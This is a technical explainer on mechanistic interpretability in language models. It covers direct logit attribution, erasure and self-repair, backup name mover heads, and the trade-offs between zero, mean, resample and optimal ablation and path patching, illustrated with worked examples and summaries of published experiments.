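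For the second group of questions, Rana computed what the last layer, layer 27, directly contributed to the forbidden word's logit:

| Outcome | MLP layer | Attention | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model avoided the word (465 prompts) | +9.7 | −1.2 | +8.5 |
| The model used the word (438 prompts) | +12.4 | −0.8 | +11.6 |

The MLP layer contributes much more than attention in both rows, and it accounts for most of the difference between the rows. But these are contributions to the forbidden word's logit alone, so they don't show how much the layer raised that word relative to others. Some difference between the rows is also inevitable, because Rana sorted the prompts by whether the model produced the word.

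Attention may matter more than its small figures suggest. Without the ban, the MLP layer's contributions were nearly identical in the two groups, so the difference arises from how the model handles the ban. Only attention can bring information about the ban to the answer position. If that information then weakens the MLP layer's support for the word, direct logit attribution counts the change under the MLP layer.

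In another experiment that supports this, Rana took 250 prompts from the full range of probabilities and replaced the residual stream at the answer position with its value from a run without the ban. Where the model had avoided the word, replacing it after layer 25 raised the word's probability by at most 0.07 on average. Replacing it after layer 27, which reproduces the answer without the ban, raised the probability by 0.38. So even after the ban's effects were removed from the answer position at layer 25, the last two layers could still read the ban from other positions and restore most of the suppression. Replacing the attention output of any single layer changed the probability by at most 0.10, so no one layer's attention explains the result.

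The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so attention to the word doesn't explain the failures. Naming the word did sometimes backfire, with the ban raising its probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. The first version of the paper, from January 2026, didn't compare failures with successes, and Rana reran every experiment to correct this and other errors.

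Rana didn't divide the MLP layers into neurons. The smaller total in successes could come from neurons that promote the word less, or from others that suppress it more. Qwen2.5's neurons are gated, so distinguishing between these explanations would require the neurons' activations on each prompt as well as their output weights.

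## How later layers erase or replace earlier contributions

Direct logit attribution measures what a component's output adds to the logits through the unembedding. But later components also take that output as input, so it affects their outputs too. A later head can cancel a large early contribution, and if a researcher removes a head, another can make up for the loss.

### Direct, indirect and total effect

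McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, use three definitions from the study of causation:

- The total effect is the change in a logit when we remove a component and let everything after it respond.
- The direct effect is the change when we remove the component's output but hold all other components at their original outputs.
- The indirect effect is the change when we keep the component's output but give the later components the outputs they would have had without it.

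Suppose head A adds 4 to a token's logit, and a later head B subtracts 4 because of what A wrote. The rest of the model adds 3.

| Run | Head A | Head B | Rest | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | +4 | −4 | +3 | 3 |
| A removed, B held fixed | 0 | −4 | +3 | −1 |
| A removed, B free to respond | 0 | 0 | +3 | 3 |
| A kept, B as it would be without A | +4 | 0 | +3 | 7 |

If we subtract each changed logit from the full model's logit, A has a direct effect of 4, a total effect of 0 and an indirect effect of −4. The direct effect equals A's direct contribution if we remove A by setting its output to zero and freeze the LayerNorm scale. The direct and indirect effects sum to the total in this example, but they may not if later components respond nonlinearly.

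Now suppose that B normally writes nothing, but writes +4 when A's output is missing. The logit is 7 with or without A, and A's three effects are again 4, −4 and 0, but this time the full model's logit includes A's 4 points. Only B's contribution in the full model distinguishes the two cases. McGrath and colleagues call the first case, where it is −4, erasure, and the second, where it is 0, self-repair. Other researchers use "self-repair" for any later change that offsets a removal, including when B stops erasing A's output because A has been removed.

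### Six heads that remove another head's output

*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* describes erasure in gelu-4l, a four-layer language model. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that models might clear information from the residual stream once later layers no longer need it, because the stream has limited room. The study looked for this kind of memory management by measuring how much of a head's output $b$ remains in a later residual vector $a$:

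$$\text{projection ratio} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

A ratio of 1 means that all of the output remains, and 0 means that none does. For head 2 in layer 0, the ratio rose to about 1 when the head wrote its output and stayed there through layer 1. It then fell to nearly 0 after the attention heads in layer 2. These are medians over 300 texts of 1,024 tokens each. Six of the layer-2 heads wrote in the opposite direction, with a combined median ratio of −0.903, so together they typically removed about 90% of the output.

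To check that these heads were responding to the early head, the researchers subtracted its output from what the OV circuits in layer 2 read. Every other part of the model still received that output. Most of the removal stopped, and a large share of the early head's output remained in the residual stream.

The researchers then chose four prompts on which attribution gives the early head a sizeable contribution to the model's prediction:

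| Prompt | Top prediction | Runner-up | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something is in the cupboard, "either on the top or on the" | bottom | top | 1.07 |
| "I went to university at Michigan" | State | University | 1.89 |
| The start of a method in a Python class | __ | get | 3.02 |
| A church is "the Seventh-day Adventist" | Church | church | 0.94 |

When the researchers replaced the early head's input with unrelated text, its direct contributions barely changed. The same replacement strongly changed the contributions of the heads with the highest attribution on each prompt. The researchers concluded that the early head, which seems to carry information about position, doesn't directly help the model choose these words.

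This test doesn't support so strong a conclusion. An output that doesn't depend on the words can still raise a logit by a constant amount, as a bias does, and the researchers did not ablate the head on the four prompts. The cancellation itself is better evidence. Across about 30,000 positions in other texts, the researchers compared how much the early head and the six later heads contributed to the top prediction's lead. The correlation was only −0.159, probably because the later heads have other functions too. When the researchers counted only what those heads wrote in response to the early head, the correlation was −0.716. The later heads therefore cancel much, but not all, of the early head's contribution.

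### What happens when a component is missing

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair, in which later layers compensate for the loss of an earlier one, in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output from other prompts. For most layers, this did less damage to the prediction than the loss of the layer's direct contribution alone would have done. Without self-repair, the damage should be at least that large, because replacing a layer's output can also disrupt later layers.

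In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the predicted token, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered that token's logit, lowered it less. For removals in the middle of the network, such changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so this self-repair doesn't depend on dropout.

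*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied single attention heads on ordinary text in several model families. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the removed head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Removing many of the late heads led to some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the correct token's logit even rose after the removal.

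#### LayerNorm, neurons and suppressing heads

Part of the repair comes from LayerNorm. A head's output tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing that output usually makes the stream smaller. The final LayerNorm then scales up the remaining contributions.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a removed head's direct effect on average. They measured this on the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most, and clipped each token's percentage to between 0 and 100% because the raw values were too extreme to average. They treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measure of its size.

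When a head is removed, neurons can also repair some of the loss by no longer erasing the head's contribution. If the head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In over 40% of the cases tested in Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect, but the neuron differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron had one of the ten largest repair effects on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions, so a few strong neurons don't fully explain the repair.

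Head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small is a suppressing head, which means it lowers the scores of words that the model is already predicting. When researchers remove the name mover heads, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so head 10.7 suppresses it less.

#### Backups or counterweights

Some heads also add more support for the right name when others are removed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed GPT-2 Small's three main name mover heads, and the right name's lead fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight other heads, known as backup name movers, had increased their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding these eight at their original outputs lowered the lead by a further 0.57, which confirms that their response partly made up for the removed heads.

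Gong and colleagues describe backup heads as dormant until the main heads fail. Ahmad and colleagues argue instead that the response is always present and that an ablation only changes its size. They varied the signal from two name mover heads in steps, from its normal value to its value in a prompt with the two names exchanged. If a backup head switches on only after a failure, its response should stay flat and then rise. Seven of the ten later heads tested responded almost linearly. Halfway through, where the signal favoured neither name, head 10.7's contribution had risen by about 0.89, compared with 0.13 for the next most responsive head.

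The second negative head, 11.10, at first gave a curved response. The curve became almost straight when the researchers controlled head 10.7 along with the name movers, which suggests that 11.10 had been responding to the name movers largely through 10.7.

The results on this task fit a gradual response better than a switch. Even in Gong and colleagues' experiment, the backups as a group contributed before the removal, and they contributed more as more of the main heads were missing. But Ahmad and colleagues note that their results don't rule out a true switch elsewhere.

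Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair may happen because each layer corrects whatever error remains in the residual stream's current estimate of the answer, so a missing correction leaves more error for later layers to correct. As this account predicts, some heads contributed less when the researchers added the heads' own output to their input. However, they saw little sign that induction heads have replacements.

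#### Redundancy in small task-trained models

Components that compensate for one another's removal also appear in models with only four layers. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained ten such models to sort numbers and tested them on longer lists than those used in training. Ye selected components that had large gradients but little effect when removed alone. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing all of them from a model together lowered it by 43.8.

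Ye describes the joint loss as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that figure compares a whole group with an average single component. The groups contained about 3.5 attention heads per model, so adding the separate losses gives a predicted drop of roughly 11 points. The joint loss is about four times that, which is still strong evidence of redundancy. The study shows how single ablations can mislead, but it doesn't test direct logit attribution because it measured gradients, not direct contributions.

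### A last layer that may correct an overshoot

Bhargav and Gu (2024), in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, describe a three-layer model whose last layer seems to work against the right answer. The model reads a sequence of vectors that follow the rule

$$a_{n+1} = c\,a_n + d$$

where the number $c$ and the vector $d$ stay the same within a sequence but differ between sequences. It has to predict the next vector without being told $c$ or $d$. It outputs the vector itself, so its answer has a correct size as well as a correct direction. Bhargav and Gu adapted direct logit attribution by taking the dot product of each head's output with the correct next vector. Heads in the first layer had positive values, heads in the second were close to zero, and heads in the last were negative.

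The first layer adds roughly 2.1 to 2.5 times the previous vector to the current one. Bhargav and Gu propose that this produces a rough overestimate, which the last layer then reduces. The last-layer heads attend to vectors similar to the one at the current position and subtract them. Replacing the QK circuits of five of these heads with an approximate similarity test left the model's error at 0.0001, which supports this account of where they attend.

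We can use the rule to check the proposed overshoot. With $d = 0$ and a multiplier of 2.3, the first layer's estimate is $(c + 2.3)\,a_{n-1}$, while the right answer is $c^2 a_{n-1}$. If $c$ is −1, the estimate is 1.3 times the right answer. But if $c$ is −1.5, the estimate is too small, at $0.8\,a_{n-1}$ instead of $2.25\,a_{n-1}$. This calculation leaves out normalisation and the MLP layers, but it suggests that the last layer must do more than reduce an overshoot. Bhargav and Gu present their account as a conjecture and report no ablation of the last-layer heads. Removing those heads and measuring whether the predictions become too large would test the conjecture directly.

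### What to put in a removed component's place

An ablation has to replace a component's output with something, and the choice can determine the result. Suppose a head adds 12 to a token's logit on half of all inputs and 8 on the other half. On an input where it adds 12, three common methods give different answers:

| Method | Replacement | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 12 |
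| Mean ablation | 10, the average | 2 |
| Resample ablation | 12 or 8, from a random input | 0 or 4 |

Zero ablation also removes the constant part of the output, which later components may use like a bias, and it can sharply change the size of the residual stream. Mean ablation keeps the constant part, so it can't show whether the model depends on it. Mean ablation also understates the difference between two kinds of input when the average includes both, as in the Sudoku ablations.

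Resample ablation uses outputs that the component produces on real inputs, but they carry information about another input. Replacing a head's output on a text about Ann with its output on a text about Bob may make the model favour Bob, which does more than remove the information about Ann. The results also vary with the randomly chosen input, so researchers need to average over many inputs.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that ablating a component does damage. Deletion is the loss of the original information, and spoofing is the insertion of misleading information. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage. For the median component of GPT-2 Small on the name task, this optimal ablation caused 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33%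 as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage from the usual methods therefore came from the replacement rather than from the missing information.

Optimal ablation has a limitation too. If a component writes the same vector on every prompt, that vector is the best constant to replace its output with, so the method assigns the component no importance. It would miss a contribution like layer 0's, which a model may need even though it doesn't vary with the task.

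An average over many inputs can also be an unusual value for a particular input. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 when the answer is Ann and 3 when it is Bob in otherwise identical prompts, but its average over all prompts is 5. Mean ablation then sets the activation well above the value for Bob instead of between the two. Ahmad and colleagues calculated how often this happens to two name mover heads. The average fell outside the range between the values for a prompt and its name-swapped partner in 40% of pairs for head 9.6, but only 8% for head 9.9.

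#### Two directions of patching

Researchers often take the replacement output from a run on a matched prompt, which is an altered version of the original. This method is called patching. They can put an output from the altered prompt into the original run to see what behavior is lost, or put an output from the original prompt into the altered run to see what behavior is restored.

Breaking a head in the original run and restoring it in the altered run can give completely different results. Suppose the right answer leads by 4 points if either of two heads carries the right name, and by 0 if neither does. Breaking one head in the original run doesn't change the lead, because the other is enough, but restoring one in the altered run recovers all 4 points. If the lead instead requires both heads, breaking one removes all 4 points and restoring one recovers none.

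Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the gap between the results of breaking a component and restoring it measures how much its effect depends on the rest of the model. They ranked GPT-2 Small's heads on the name task using each method. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.92 when the altered prompt swapped the two names, but 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 Medium, the correlation with unrelated names was only 0.15. The backup name movers ranked low when the researchers broke one head at a time, while heads that detect the repeated name seemed to do almost nothing when the researchers restored one head at a time.

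### Patching along one path

Path patching changes a component's output along one route and leaves the other routes unchanged. In the example with heads A and B, we could remove A's output from what B reads but leave it in the residual stream. B would then write 0 instead of −4, and the logit would rise from 3 to 7. So A lowers the logit by 4 through B, which we would not see from an ordinary ablation of A.

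The gelu-4l experiment tested the layer-2 heads as a group by removing the early head's output only from the input to their OV circuits. It could therefore show that these heads erase the output and that they do so in response to reading it.

The method takes more work as models grow. GPT-2 Small has more than 11,000 pairs in which one head or MLP layer can feed directly into a later one, and the input to a later head can affect its query, key or value. Researchers usually need a reason to test a particular path first.

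### New prompts and control components

A component may look important on a few prompts partly by chance, especially if a researcher chose it from 144 heads. Testing it on prompts that weren't used to choose it reduces this risk. A control shows how much of the effect almost any component would produce.

Gong and colleagues used both. They looked for heads whose ablation does more damage once the name movers are gone. Their method had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.94, meaning that a randomly chosen known backup had a 94% chance of ranking above a randomly chosen other head. To test whether any disturbance of similar size would expose the same backups, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 most similar to the name movers in depth and damage. On new prompts, removing these sets gave an average AUC of only 0.40, so the result depended on which heads were removed.

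After removing the name movers, they also kept the original outputs of the eight heads that their method ranked highest. The right name's lead fell by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads. The random result varied by 0.37, so a single random control could have been misleading.

### What agreement between attribution and ablation establishes

Suppose a head directly adds 2 to the right answer's lead, and replacing its output lowers the lead by about 2. Its direct contribution is then a good estimate of its total effect for those prompts and that replacement. Later components may still have used the head's output, because their effects on the lead can cancel. For example, the output might cause one later head to add 1 and another to subtract 1. The head may also have copied the answer from an earlier component instead of computing it.

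An attribution can be correct even when ablation gives a different result. When a backup component takes over for an ablated one, the attribution correctly describes the full model, while the ablation measures a model in which the backup has already responded. When a later head erases an early head's contribution, both contributions are correct terms in the sum, but crediting the early head alone is misleading. Measuring all the contributions again after the ablation shows which later components changed.

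Direct contributions are safest to interpret in the last layer because few or no components can respond to them. In GPT-2 Small, the last MLP layer can still respond to the last attention heads' output, but no later component reads the MLP layer's own output. In the Pythia models, the attention and MLP layers within a block work in parallel, so no later component reads the last attention heads' output either. LayerNorm can still change the effect of zeroing a head. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found cases where zeroing a head raised the correct token's logit even though the head's direct contribution was positive.

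Attribution remains a useful first step because one run gives a value for every component. GPT-2 Small has 156 heads and MLP layers, so ablating each separately takes 156 more runs, and ablating every pair takes 12,090. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest. The most important components will therefore often stay near the top of the ranking even if attribution gives a value that is far off.

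Repeating the attribution after an ablation can find some of what the first run missed. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much their direct contribution changed after the name movers were ablated, which scored 0.97 at finding the known backup heads. Ablating one head at a time in the intact model scored 0.60. The comparison somewhat favours attribution, because researchers first identified these backups with a similar measure. The method also requires knowing which two names to compare, but it needs only two runs per prompt and gives a short list of heads to test by patching.
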